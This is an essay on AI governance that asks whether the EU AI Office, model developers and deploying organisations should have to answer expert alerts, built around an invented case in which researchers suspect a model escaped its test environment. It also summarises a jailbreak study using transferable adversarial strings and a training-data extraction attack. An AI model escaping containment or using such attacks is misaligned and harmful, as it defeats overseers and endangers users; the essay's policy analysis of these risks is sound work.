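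Qualified alerts and act-or-explain recommendations therefore work well in different situations, and a system could use both. The ESRB's procedure is slow mainly because recipients have to change policies and assessors have to grade dozens of replies. If the AI Office has just spent two weeks deciding to close an alert, it already has its reasons and could write them down the same day.

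## Should the regulator have to answer?

The AI Office can find out what happened in the researchers' three odd runs even if the developer doesn't cooperate willingly, which the hospital, the bank, the airline and the experts cannot do. The main reason to make the regulator answer an alert is that it can check the facts first.

A regulator can also weigh interests that others have little reason to consider together. Suppose the model did escape, but only during long programming tasks. Withdrawing it would protect other people's computers, but the hospital would lose a tool that drafts its letters without trouble. The developer would think mainly of its sales, and the hospital of its patients. The AI Office could decide that the developer should block long unsupervised programming tasks and leave other uses available, and it could apply that decision across the EU.

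Requiring an answer would also expose neglect. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the office studied an alert for two weeks and closed it or never opened the file. If the office must answer by a known date, the panel can at least tell which alerts the office has ignored.

### Three American duties to answer

Three US laws require regulators to answer recommendations from another body.

| | Transport | Nuclear weapons sites | Finance |
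|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | National Transportation Safety Board | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Financial Stability Oversight Council |
| Who must answer | Secretary of Transportation | Secretary of Energy | The financial regulator concerned |
| Deadline | 90 days | 45 days from publication, plus up to 45 more | 90 days |
| Possible answers | Adopt, adopt in part or refuse | Accept or reject, in whole or in part | Impose the standard or a similar one, or explain |
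| After a refusal | The board publishes the reasons | The board reaffirms or revises, and the Secretary decides again | The council reports to Congress |

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, but it cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Secretary of Transportation must give a timetable for each recommendation the department adopts and reasons for any it refuses. The NTSB puts each recommendation and reply in a free online database. For recommendations about airlines, the Secretary must also report to Congress every year and explain any missed deadline.

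Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations the NTSB has closed since 1967, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. The 82% rate excludes recommendations that are still open, of which there were 1,143 at the end of September 2025, according to the NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page says that closing one "usually takes several years". An older investigation by News21, a student journalism project, found that the average time to carry out a recommendation had risen from 3.4 to 5.4 years over a decade.

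The regulators' record is weaker. At the end of 2025, the NTSB had 197 open recommendations to the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard for which it considered the response unacceptable. Sixty of them were with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* looked at 25 years of recommendations to the FAA and found that nearly a quarter had either ended in "unacceptable action" or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism centre's finding that the federal rail regulator had acted on five of 81 recommendations.

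None of these figures can measure the effect of the duty to answer. The 82% covers companies, states and trade associations as well as the federal government. The NTSB asks all of them to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, according to its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*. But the law requiring the Secretary of Transportation to reply does not apply to those outside the federal government. In a crude comparison of recommendations closed in 2025, the Transportation Department's agencies reached an acceptable result in 27 of 33 cases, and everyone else did so in 86 of 92.

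The comparison doesn't support the idea that the legal duty explains the high overall rate. It also doesn't show that a duty makes people less cooperative, because a federal rule is harder to change than a company's training manual, and these are small numbers from one year. The NTSB also counted 356 "safety actions" in 2025, which are improvements its work brought about without a formal recommendation, so some recommended changes would presumably have happened without a duty to answer. The NTSB itself decides which results count as acceptable.

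Replies can vary widely, as they did after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB made urgent recommendations that March, and by its account the Secretary acted on them immediately. It issued 50 recommendations with its final report in January 2026. The NTSB had said the number of arrivals per hour contributed to congestion at the airport. The FAA replied that it was evaluating that number and would decide on any change after an analysis in 2027, according to The Air Current. Such a reply can be on time and still leave the matter open for another year. In July 2026 the NTSB's chair was still insisting that all 50 recommendations "must be implemented" (Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

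### When the addressee stops answering

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. Its procedure, set out in the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), is much more demanding than the NTSB's. The board first sends the Secretary of Energy a draft and allows 30 days for comments. It then publishes the final recommendation, which the Secretary must accept or reject. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board must reaffirm or revise its advice, and the Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasoning and send it to Congress.

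After accepting a recommendation, the Secretary has 90 days to produce a plan and normally a year to carry it out. If the work is unaffordable or would interfere with maintaining the weapons stockpile, the Secretary must report this to the President and Congress. When the board sees an imminent or severe threat, its recommendation goes to the President, who decides.

Even so, answers have been slow. In September 2019 the board had to demand that the department formally accept or reject a recommendation about the Pantex plant in Texas, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019). The department accepted it, and the board closed it in January 2025, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The department also accepted recommendations from 2020 and 2023, both still open in September 2025, and rejected one from 2019 about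 tritium facilities in South Carolina. It accepted three of the four, but four recommendations are too few to give a meaningful acceptance rate.

In 2026 the arrangement largely broke down. Lee (2026), writing to Congress in July as a member of the board, said the department had met none of the safety-plan commitments that were due or overdue in the first half of the year. It had also refused eight requests for access outright, some of them for meetings and reports that the board's staff had long had access to. In April the board had asked the Secretary how the department would fix this, and had received no reply by July.

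The board had too few members to press the point. The law gives it five, but it had been down to one since October 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that October that the board would lose its power to make formal recommendations by January 2026 unless it gained new members.

So a detailed duty with short deadlines did not make an unwilling department answer. But it let Lee give Congress a dated list of what the department owed, which would have been hard to compile if the law had only invited the Secretary to consider the board's views. The comparison with the AI Office is also imperfect, because the Energy Department owns the sites whose safety it regulates and so defends its own work when it answers the board. The AI Office would be answering about somebody else's model and should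 have less to defend, though a risk it overlooked may still embarrass it.

### A duty that regulators can head off

The financial rule comes from section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform of 2010. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the main US financial regulators, can recommend stricter standards for a risky financial activity. It must first consult the regulators and invite public comments. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* then requires the regulator in charge to impose those standards or similar ones that the council accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it won't.

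There is no useful acceptance rate for section 120. In its best-known use, the council proposed recommendations on money market funds in November 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates those funds, adopted its own reforms in 2014, before the council had made any recommendation final, so the 90 days never began to run. Perhaps the prospect of having to explain itself in public encouraged the regulator to act, which would count in favour of the rule. But its staff had been working on reforms before the council stepped in, and the two influences can't be separated from one episode.

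The requirement to consult first would not suit alerts well. The council was dealing with a market-wide weakness that regulators had known about for years. If the Scientific Panel had to publish a draft alert and collect comments, it would reveal a possible flaw in the containment software before anyone had fixed it. The nuclear board's practice of sending a confidential draft to the addressee would be safer, but 30 days is a long time to wait if the researchers are right.

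### Staff, paperwork and priorities

The most practical objection is that the AI Office is small. According to a parliamentary answer from Virkkunen, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, it employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The safety unit's figure is slightly above the 36 that Stan gave, but answering alerts would still take up time that these few dozen people could spend testing models.

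Somebody also has to read the answers. The NTSB has a dedicated division for this, which reviewed 132 responses in 2025 and made 138 follow-up calls and emails. The panel's members would have to do this work alongside their other jobs.

A duty to answer may also produce defensive paperwork. An official who expects critics to read a refusal will have lawyers review it, and they will probably make it longer and vaguer. In 1996 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had to recommend that the FAA's first replies to the NTSB include target dates for the work it agreed to do. Officials may also open an investigation they think is pointless, because that is easier to defend than closing the alert. This would be worse than a vague letter because it would also take up the developer's time.

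The objection about priorities is more a matter of principle. The panel's members are unelected and have their own research interests. If the AI Office must reply in writing to every alert, a majority of the panel can make it deal with their preferred subject sooner. Members may sincerely believe that the risk they study, such as cyberattacks or manipulation, is the most urgent one. But the Commission answers to the European Parliament for how it uses its staff, and the panel does not.

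This is less worrying than it sounds. The AI Office has to evaluate alerts anyway, so a duty to give reasons would only add a letter at the end, in which the office could say that other work matters more. An alert also needs 31 votes, so a few enthusiastic experts cannot overload the office on their own.

### What 5, 20 or 50 alerts would cost

The amount of work depends on how many alerts arrive. The estimate below is based on guesses. It assumes that three people work on each alert for the full two weeks, or 30 working days in total, and that writing the reasons takes another three days. It also assumes that one alert in four leads to an investigation that occupies four people for 60 days each. The unit's 40 staff each work 200 days a year, or 8,000 days between them.

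| Alerts a year | Evaluating them | Writing reasons | Investigating | Total days | Share of the unit's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 15 | 300 | 465 | 6% |
| 20 | 600 | 60 | 1,200 | 1,860 | 23% |
| 50 | 1,500 | 150 | 3,000 | 4,650 | 58% |

Fifty alerts a year would overwhelm the unit, but writing the reasons would take only about 2% of its time. The rest of the work would come from evaluations, which the present rules already require, and investigations, which the AI Office chooses whether to open. If staff wrote defensively and each answer took 20 days instead of three, fifty answers would take 1,000 days, and all work on alerts would rise to 69% of the unit's time. The workload therefore depends more on how long each answer takes than on the duty to answer.

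Fifty alerts also seem unlikely for now, since none has become public in the panel's first six months. A more realistic danger is that several arrive close together. If five came in the fortnight after a widely reported incident, 15 people would have to drop their other work. The AI Office could cope better if the rules let it answer related alerts together.

### What EU law would allow

EU law limits how far an institution can delegate its decisions. In the leading case, *Meroni* (1958), the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a financial scheme for scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its supervision, but not wide discretion, because the delegates would then be making policy choices that the treaty had entrusted to the High Authority. The Court has since become more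 flexible. In 2014 it upheld the power of the EU's securities markets authority to restrict short selling in emergencies, because the legislation set precise conditions for using that power.

A law that made the AI Office restrict a model whenever 31 panel members voted to do so would conflict with this doctrine, because it would transfer a good deal of discretion to the panel, including the judgement of whether three odd runs justify taking a tool away from a hospital. A duty to answer would leave that judgement with the AI Office.

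*Pfizer Animal Health* (case T-13/99, decided in 2002) seems to offer the panel more. The Council had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health, and Pfizer, which made the product, went to court. The court upheld the ban. It said that the EU institutions could depart from a scientific opinion, but only if they gave specific reasons of a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. It also echoed the objection about unelected experts, saying that scientific legitimacy alone is not a sufficient basis for exercising public authority.

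One can argue that this should apply to a closed alert, because the panel is an official scientific body and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions. But the argument has two weak points. First, an alert can rest on a suspicion, and an office that closes it for lack of staff has not contradicted any scientific finding. Second, and more importantly, Pfizer could bring its case because the ban took its product off the market. Closing an alert probably changes nobody's legal position, so there may be no act for a court to review.

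The judgment may help developers more than it helps the panel. If the panel advised that a faulty monitoring tool had produced the odd traffic, and the Commission restricted the model anyway, the developer could challenge the restriction and demand reasons as scientific as the panel's. If the Commission instead ignored a warning from the panel, the panel would have no similar remedy.

Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU allows legal action against an institution that unlawfully fails to act. A member state or the European Parliament could use it if the AI Office let its two-week deadline pass without a decision. The claimant would first have to call on the Commission to act and then wait two months. In the invented case, the decision is due on 7 April 2027. A government that wrote to the Commission the next day could not sue before 8 June, and the judgment would probably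 take more than a year after that.

The Commission could end the matter at any point by taking a position, and a letter closing the alert would normally be enough. The court would not order an investigation, because under the Act the Commission "may" use its powers but does not have to. The panel probably could not sue, since it is neither an EU institution nor a legal person. Its members and the researchers would have to show that the Commission owed them a legally binding act, or one that concerned them directly and individually, and they seem to have almost no chance of doing so. They could complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticise poor administration but cannot overrule the Commission.

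EU law therefore allows a duty to give reasons but does not clearly impose one. The Commission's 2025 regulation already requires reasons when a request for assistance is refused, and the Commission could probably extend that duty to alerts without amending the AI Act.

### Alerts that cross borders

Suppose the developer in the invented case is American and the airline is Canadian. The AI Office could restrict the model in the EU, but it could not protect the airline's passengers in Toronto. Nor can any EU law make a Canadian or American regulator answer the panel. The EU could require the AI Office to consider passing an alert on to foreign authorities and to tell the panel whether it had done so. The EU would first need confidentiality agreements with those authorities.

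Virkkunen has warned that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack are often international and likely to recur. She is pursuing a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The open letter to EU leaders asks them to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. Its name is similar to that of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that Mark Carney chaired before he became Canada's prime minister. The Financial Stability Board coordinates finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It has no power over banks, and its members are not legally bound to follow its recommendations.

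If the new board worked the same way, it would address governments and their regulators, and the AI Office might have to answer both the board and the panel. An international monitoring body created by a global agreement could also write to developers directly, but it would need either their consent or national laws that made them reply. Most of the largest developers are in the United States and China, so the body would depend heavily on two governments that may not want it.

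If the board wrote to every government at once, each could assume that another was dealing with the matter. It would do better to name one regulator to answer each alert, with copies sent to the rest. The regulator in the developer's home country could probably get the records fastest, but may also be the most reluctant to harm a national champion. If that regulator lacks the power to demand records, or won't use it, the AI Office would be a sensible second choice for any model on sale in the EU.

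## Should the developer have to answer?

The AI Office could tell the researchers what it thinks of their three odd runs, but it would have to get most of its facts from the developer. Requiring the developer to answer the alert directly would be quicker.

The developer already has the records and the model, so it could repeat the two hundred tasks in a few days. If it found a fault, a change to the version on its servers would reach the hospital, the bank and the airline the same day.

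The developer also created the risk and makes money from the model, so it seems fair for it to pay for the checking. But this doesn't settle whom it should answer to. The Commission can already demand information from developers, so an opponent could reasonably ask what a second duty would add.

A duty to answer would require a response from the developer even if the AI Office didn't ask for one. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the "first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers where talks are not sufficient. Talks may well be the friendlier way to get a model fixed, but they have no set end date. A duty triggered by the alert would give the developer a deadline from the first day.

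An answer could also reveal decisions that developers now make in private. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that somebody at the company decides what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires the company to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Similarly, under a duty to answer, the developer could still treat three odd runs in two hundred as noise, but it would have to disclose that it had done so.

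### Four objections

A duty to answer doesn't require the developer to change its model. The hospital can keep using its tool, the developer keeps its customers, and the answer may be that nothing is wrong. This is the obvious reply to a company that objects to doing work for people who merely suspect something.

That reply is right about the model but understates the work. Before the developer can honestly write "a faulty monitoring tool produced the traffic", somebody has to read the tool's records and, if they are unclear, run the tasks again. Suppose this takes four engineers two weeks, or 40 working days. A company with thousands of staff would hardly notice, but a firm of thirty would lose about 7% of a month's work. The smaller firm could cope with one such request but not a dozen, so it matters that an alert needs 31 votes on the Scientific Panel.

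The second objection is that the company has had no hearing. It gains the rights to reply in writing and to see the evidence only in proceedings that may end in a fine, and it may never learn of an alert. A duty to answer would give the company an early chance to say that the researchers misconfigured their test.

The chance to answer is less welcome to a developer if the Commission can later use the answer against it. EU law gives some protection. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could compel a company to supply facts and documents but could not compel it to admit an infringement. If the same rule applied to alerts, a developer would have to say what its logs show, but not whether it had neglected its risk assessment. Lawyers would review every draft with that distinction in mind, so the answer would probably be narrower than the one the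 developer's engineers would have given informally.

The standard reply is weakest against the objection about publicity. If a newspaper reports that 31 experts suspect a model of breaking out of its test environment, a hospital that uses the model may cancel its contract the same week. The developer then loses a customer even though no authority has ordered anything, and it may not get that customer back when the experts find their mistake. Publicizing a flaw before it is fixed may also help attackers.

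But the damage comes from publishing the alert, and a duty to answer doesn't require anyone to publish it at once. The panel could send the alert in confidence and publish it only after the developer has replied, so that readers would see the suspicion and the explanation together. This would protect the company from an unfair first headline but not from the consequences of a poor explanation, and I can't see why it should.

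The last objection is that experts would be exercising public power over private firms. But the power would come from the legislature that created the duty, and the experts would only trigger it. Individuals can already do something similar under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Anyone can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has a month to comply or explain its refusal. The comparison is imperfect because these people have a personal right at stake and panel members don't. Still, if one customer can oblige a company to write a reasoned letter, it is hard to see a constitutional problem in letting 31 appointed experts do the same, though there would be one if their vote could take the model off the market.

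### Air accidents: 90 days to reply, 60 to judge

Private companies in aviation already have duties of this kind. Every EU member state has an independent authority that investigates air accidents and recommends ways to prevent future ones. Under Article 18 of Regulation 996/2010 (consolidated text on EUR-Lex), the recipient of a recommendation must report within 90 days what it has done or is considering, and must give its reasons if it takes no action.

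The investigators then have 60 days to tell the addressee whether they find the reply adequate. If they disagree with a decision to do nothing, they must explain why. The American NTSB also judges the replies it receives, but the European rule puts a deadline on the investigators as well as on the recipient.

The regulation's wording leaves some doubt about who the addressees are. Under Article 17, investigators send their recommendations to "the authorities concerned", while Article 18 refers to "the addressee" and to "each entity" that receives one. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2019) counts airlines and manufacturers among the addressees. It would be better for a law on AI alerts to name developers explicitly.

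The regulation also deals with two of the objections above. Before publishing a final report, the investigators must seek comments from the authorities and, through them, from the manufacturer and the airline, all of whom must keep the draft confidential. And a recommendation may "in no case create a presumption of blame or liability", so a manufacturer can change a part without seeming to admit that the old one caused the crash. A similar sentence in the AI Act would make it easier for a developer to admit that the researchers had found something, although customers could still draw their own conclusions.

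It is less clear how well the duty works. According to the European Commission, investigators had recorded 1,810 recommendations in a shared database by the end of 2015, after nearly four years. That figure shows that investigators used the system, but not whether anyone acted on the recommendations. The evaluation, which covers the years to 2017, found "still a lack of follow-up" by recipients, but concluded that the detailed rules were useful for improving follow-up. It drew on interviews, a survey and case studies, and had no similar group of airlines without the duty for comparison.

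The deadlines would also be too long for a suspected escape. If the developer in the invented case received the alert on 1 March 2027, its reply would be due on 30 May and the panel's verdict on 29 July. Long deadlines are workable in aviation because regulators have separate powers to ground an aircraft in the meantime. The AI Office has comparable powers over models, but it may need the developer's answer to know whether to use them.

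### Coroners: 56 days, and many missing replies

In England and Wales, a coroner investigates deaths that were violent, unnatural or unexplained. If the investigation reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must send a "prevention of future deaths report" to anyone with the power to reduce that risk. Under the Coroners (Investigations) Regulations 2013, the recipient must reply within 56 days, either describing what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or explaining why it proposes no action. The coroner can extend the deadline.

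The recipients include hospitals, ministries, care homes and companies. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, had seen a great deal of material about self-harm online before she died. In October 2022 the coroner who had investigated her death wrote to Meta, Pinterest, Snapchat and Twitter, with replies due on 8 December. Large technology companies have therefore already had a duty to answer an independent official's concerns about a digital product.

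Research suggests that recipients often fail to reply. *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (France, Aronson, Heneghan and colleagues, 2023) examined 704 reports involving medicines or drugs of abuse, published on the judiciary's website from July 2013 to February 2022. Those reports called for 1,245 responses. The website carried 615 of them, and the other 630, or 51%, were missing.

Dernie and colleagues (2023) used the same method in *Preventable deaths involving falls in England and Wales, 2013–22*. Of 527 reports about fatal falls, 56.7% had received a response. Organisations that responded most often described new protocols (58.5%), better training (44.6%) or audits (34.3%).

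The true reply rates are probably higher than these numbers, because recipients may have sent responses that nobody uploaded. Many of the recipients were parts of the National Health Service, which tells us only a little about how a software company would behave. The studies also counted what organisations promised to do and didn't check later whether they had done it.

About half the expected replies to coroners' reports were unpublished, even though the law requires a reply by a clear deadline. This is probably partly because the law sets no penalty for silence, and because for years nobody systematically chased the missing replies. The Chief Coroner has since begun to publish the names of recipients who don't respond, which costs very little and might embarrass a company that depends on its customers' trust. A developer's failure to answer a single alert would also be easier to notice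 than a hospital trust's failure to answer one of thousands of reports.

Coroners don't assess the replies they get. A care home can answer that it has "reviewed its procedures", and the matter usually ends there. Air accident investigators at least have to say whether they are satisfied with a reply.

### What developers owe outsiders today

The developer currently has no general legal duty to reply to the researchers. Most rules on AI developers require them to report incidents to a government.

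Article 55 of the AI Act, for example, requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Three odd runs in a sealed test environment have harmed nobody, so the developer could probably decide that they weren't a serious incident. If the researchers are right about the escape, the developer ought to consider their finding in its risk assessment, but it wouldn't have to tell them what it concluded.

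Under the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, and a death within ten. They must also give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release and promise not to retaliate against them for publishing what they find. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

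This gives an evaluator some leverage, because a company that knows the findings will come out in six weeks has a reason to discuss them. It doesn't give the evaluator a right to an answer. The AI Office is working on who counts as a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop in July 2026 where experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. A good score might help researchers get a developer's attention, but it alone would not oblige the developer to reply.

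The Code does at least make it hard for a signatory to claim that nobody there could answer a letter. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

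California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the office. However, the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer counts only under certain conditions. The researchers' suspicion would probably not qualify.

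SB 53 contains a small duty to respond, but only to certain employees. Large developers must let these employees raise concerns about catastrophic risks anonymously, and must then update them every month on the investigation and any action. If one of the developer's own safety staff had noticed the three odd runs, that person might be entitled to these updates, while the independent researchers would not be, even with the same logs. Legislators evidently thought that developers could manage regular answers.

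New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. That is much shorter than California's usual deadline, but the duty is still to report to a government.

Most recently, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor sees far more than an outside researcher, and a company will find it awkward to ignore an auditor it has just hired. But the company is the auditor's client, and the commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027 and may clarify what a company must do when its auditor finds a fault.

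| | What sets the duty off | Who hears from the developer | What the outside finder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | AI Office and national authorities | No right to an answer |
| Code of Practice | A serious incident | AI Office and national authorities | Limits on delaying publication, for some evaluators |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services; if the danger is imminent, an authority such as the police | No right to an answer; certain employees get monthly updates |
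| RAISE Act | A safety incident | New York State | No right to an answer |
| Six companies' auditors | An audit | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |

The gap is therefore at the stage where an alert would be most useful, before a model has done serious damage. The developer must tell a government within days after such damage occurs, but it doesn't have to even read a warning from outsiders who suspect the model could cause it.

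### What the Commission asked in August

The Commission has shown some interest in this gap. In its first formal requests for information, in August 2026, it wanted to know how much access developers gave external evaluators, how they took outside safety recommendations into account, and how they monitored their models after release, Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In Dublin in October, she described the requests more generally, as covering security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

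Reports differ on how many companies had to answer the safety questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv links that figure to questions about copyright and reports that safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out companies it was already in close contact with.

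A developer that keeps ignoring such requests risks a fine, so it has a duty to answer. But it must give that answer to the Commission, which is asking about its general practices. A company could truthfully reply that it has a mailbox for outside recommendations and a team that reads them, and still never write back to the researchers.

The replies could still help whoever drafts a duty to respond. If most developers already answer serious outside findings within a month, a one-month legal deadline would require little change from them and would mainly affect slower developers. If most have no procedure, the case for a duty is stronger, but they would need time to set one up. Either way, somebody would have to check what developers say. The open letter that Uuk describes complains that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and an answer to an alert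 would be another such declaration unless the AI Office could compare it with the records.

### Lessons from flaw reporting

Software companies have dealt with unwelcome reports from outsiders for decades. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a security hole privately, the company gets some time to fix it, and then the researcher publishes. Researchers have sometimes done the same with AI. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT would leak passages of its training data when asked to repeat a single word forever. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, 90 days later.

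That worked because both sides followed a custom. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argued that such customs are far less developed for general-purpose AI than for software security. It made three proposals. Researchers should file standard reports that identify the system, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it, and should follow agreed rules while testing. Developers should run disclosure programmes that cover more than security holes, and should protect researchers who act in good faith from legal threats. Somebody should also build a shared system for passing reports to everyone they affect.

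Later work suggests that the second proposal had not yet been fully adopted. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI. Policies often excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The sample included many small firms, so the largest developers may not be as hard to reach. But the researchers in the invented case might have trouble finding where to report that a model may have escaped, because this is neither an ordinary software bug nor a complaint about a bad answer.

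The law should not require developers to answer every such report. Anyone can file one, and AI has made it easy to file hundreds. The maintainers of curl, a free tool that much of the internet uses to transfer data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 because worthless AI-written reports were taking up so much of their time. A developer that had to give reasons to every sender would face the same problem and would also need lawyers. An alert from the Scientific Panel is different because a majority of its members have to vote for it. Developers should probably accept reports from anyone as a matter of custom, but be legally required to answer only expert alerts.

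### When several developers share a flaw

The same flaw can affect AI models from several companies. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang, Carlini and colleagues used openly available models to find strings of odd-looking text that made those models comply with harmful requests. They then tried the same strings on commercial models. The best combination of strings worked on 87.9% of requests to GPT-3.5, 53.6% to GPT-4, 66% to Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% to Anthropic's Claude 2.

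If only one of those developers had received the report, the others would have gone on selling models with a weakness they didn't know about. A joint answer from all of them would have concealed the difference between 87.9% and 2.1%. Each developer therefore needs to receive the alert and answer for its own model.

Somebody must decide who else is told about an alert, and leaving that decision to the companies has gone badly before. In June 2017 Google researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that affected most modern processors. The companies worked on fixes in secret for seven months. Intel did not tell the US government's computer emergency team, which learned of the flaws when they became public in January 2018. The companies had good reason to tell few others, since every extra recipient could leak the details. But they also decided, without any public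 authority, which computer users would have fixes ready in time.

AI developers have begun to make similar arrangements. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This may be the fastest way to warn a competitor, but the agreement leaves out developers outside the forum and gives members no obligations to the researchers who find the flaws.

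The coordinating centre that Longpre and colleagues propose would be better placed to reach everyone. For expert alerts in the EU, the AI Office could fill that role, since it already receives the panel's alerts through a secure channel and has contacts at the companies. Suppose the researchers' odd traffic came from a flaw in containment software that four developers use. The Office could send all four the same alert on the same day and collect their answers separately. It should not share one company's answer with the others, because the answer may contain trade secrets, but it could tell all four as soon as one had found a fix. The maker of the containment software should get the alert too, even though it has never built a model, because it may be the only one that can repair the flaw.

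## Should the organisations that use the model have to answer?

The developer may need weeks to repair the model behind the three odd runs, but a customer such as the bank could stop giving it long programming tasks the same afternoon. This is the main reason to give deployers a duty of their own.

The danger also depends on what people do with the model. A bank that gives it long programming tasks, as the researchers did, faces more danger than a hospital that has it draft appointment letters. The bank knows how it uses the model, but the developer may see only that a customer sends a lot of requests, and the AI Office may not know that the bank uses the model.

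Few of the thousands of organisations that use the model could judge the alert for themselves. A hospital's IT department would probably forward it to the supplier and send back whatever the supplier wrote. The AI Office might then get the same answer from several hundred hospitals, although one letter to the supplier would have been enough.

Switching a system off in a hurry can also hurt people. In June 2024 a ransomware attack severely disrupted Synnovis, a company that analyses blood samples for London hospitals. Two hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 appointments and about 1,700 procedures, and one of them later named a long wait for a blood result among the factors in a patient's death. A tool that drafts letters is much less critical, but a hospital that relies on it can't replace it with typists at short notice. A duty to answer alerts wouldn't force organisations to withdraw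 a tool, but a manager who doesn't understand an alert may decide that the safest reply is to say the tool has been switched off.

### When users have downloaded the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't fix or recall downloaded copies, so the people running them may be the only ones who can act.

Organisations that use an open-weight model can be hard for its developer to find. In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. One of them, Airbnb, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so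 if Alibaba learned of a fault in Qwen, it would have no customer record showing that Airbnb needed a warning.

Other organisations use a model indirectly, through another company's product. Fortune (2026) reports that Harvey, a legal technology company, built its Tenet model on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A law firm that buys Harvey's product could read an alert about Kimi K3 without realising that it was affected.

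The committees' Republican chairmen think such models will be difficult to remove. In their foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee report, they write that tracing adapted and renamed copies is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment" and that replacing them can take months. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees expect removal to take several years and cost taxpayers billions if Chinese models become established across the economy. They compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

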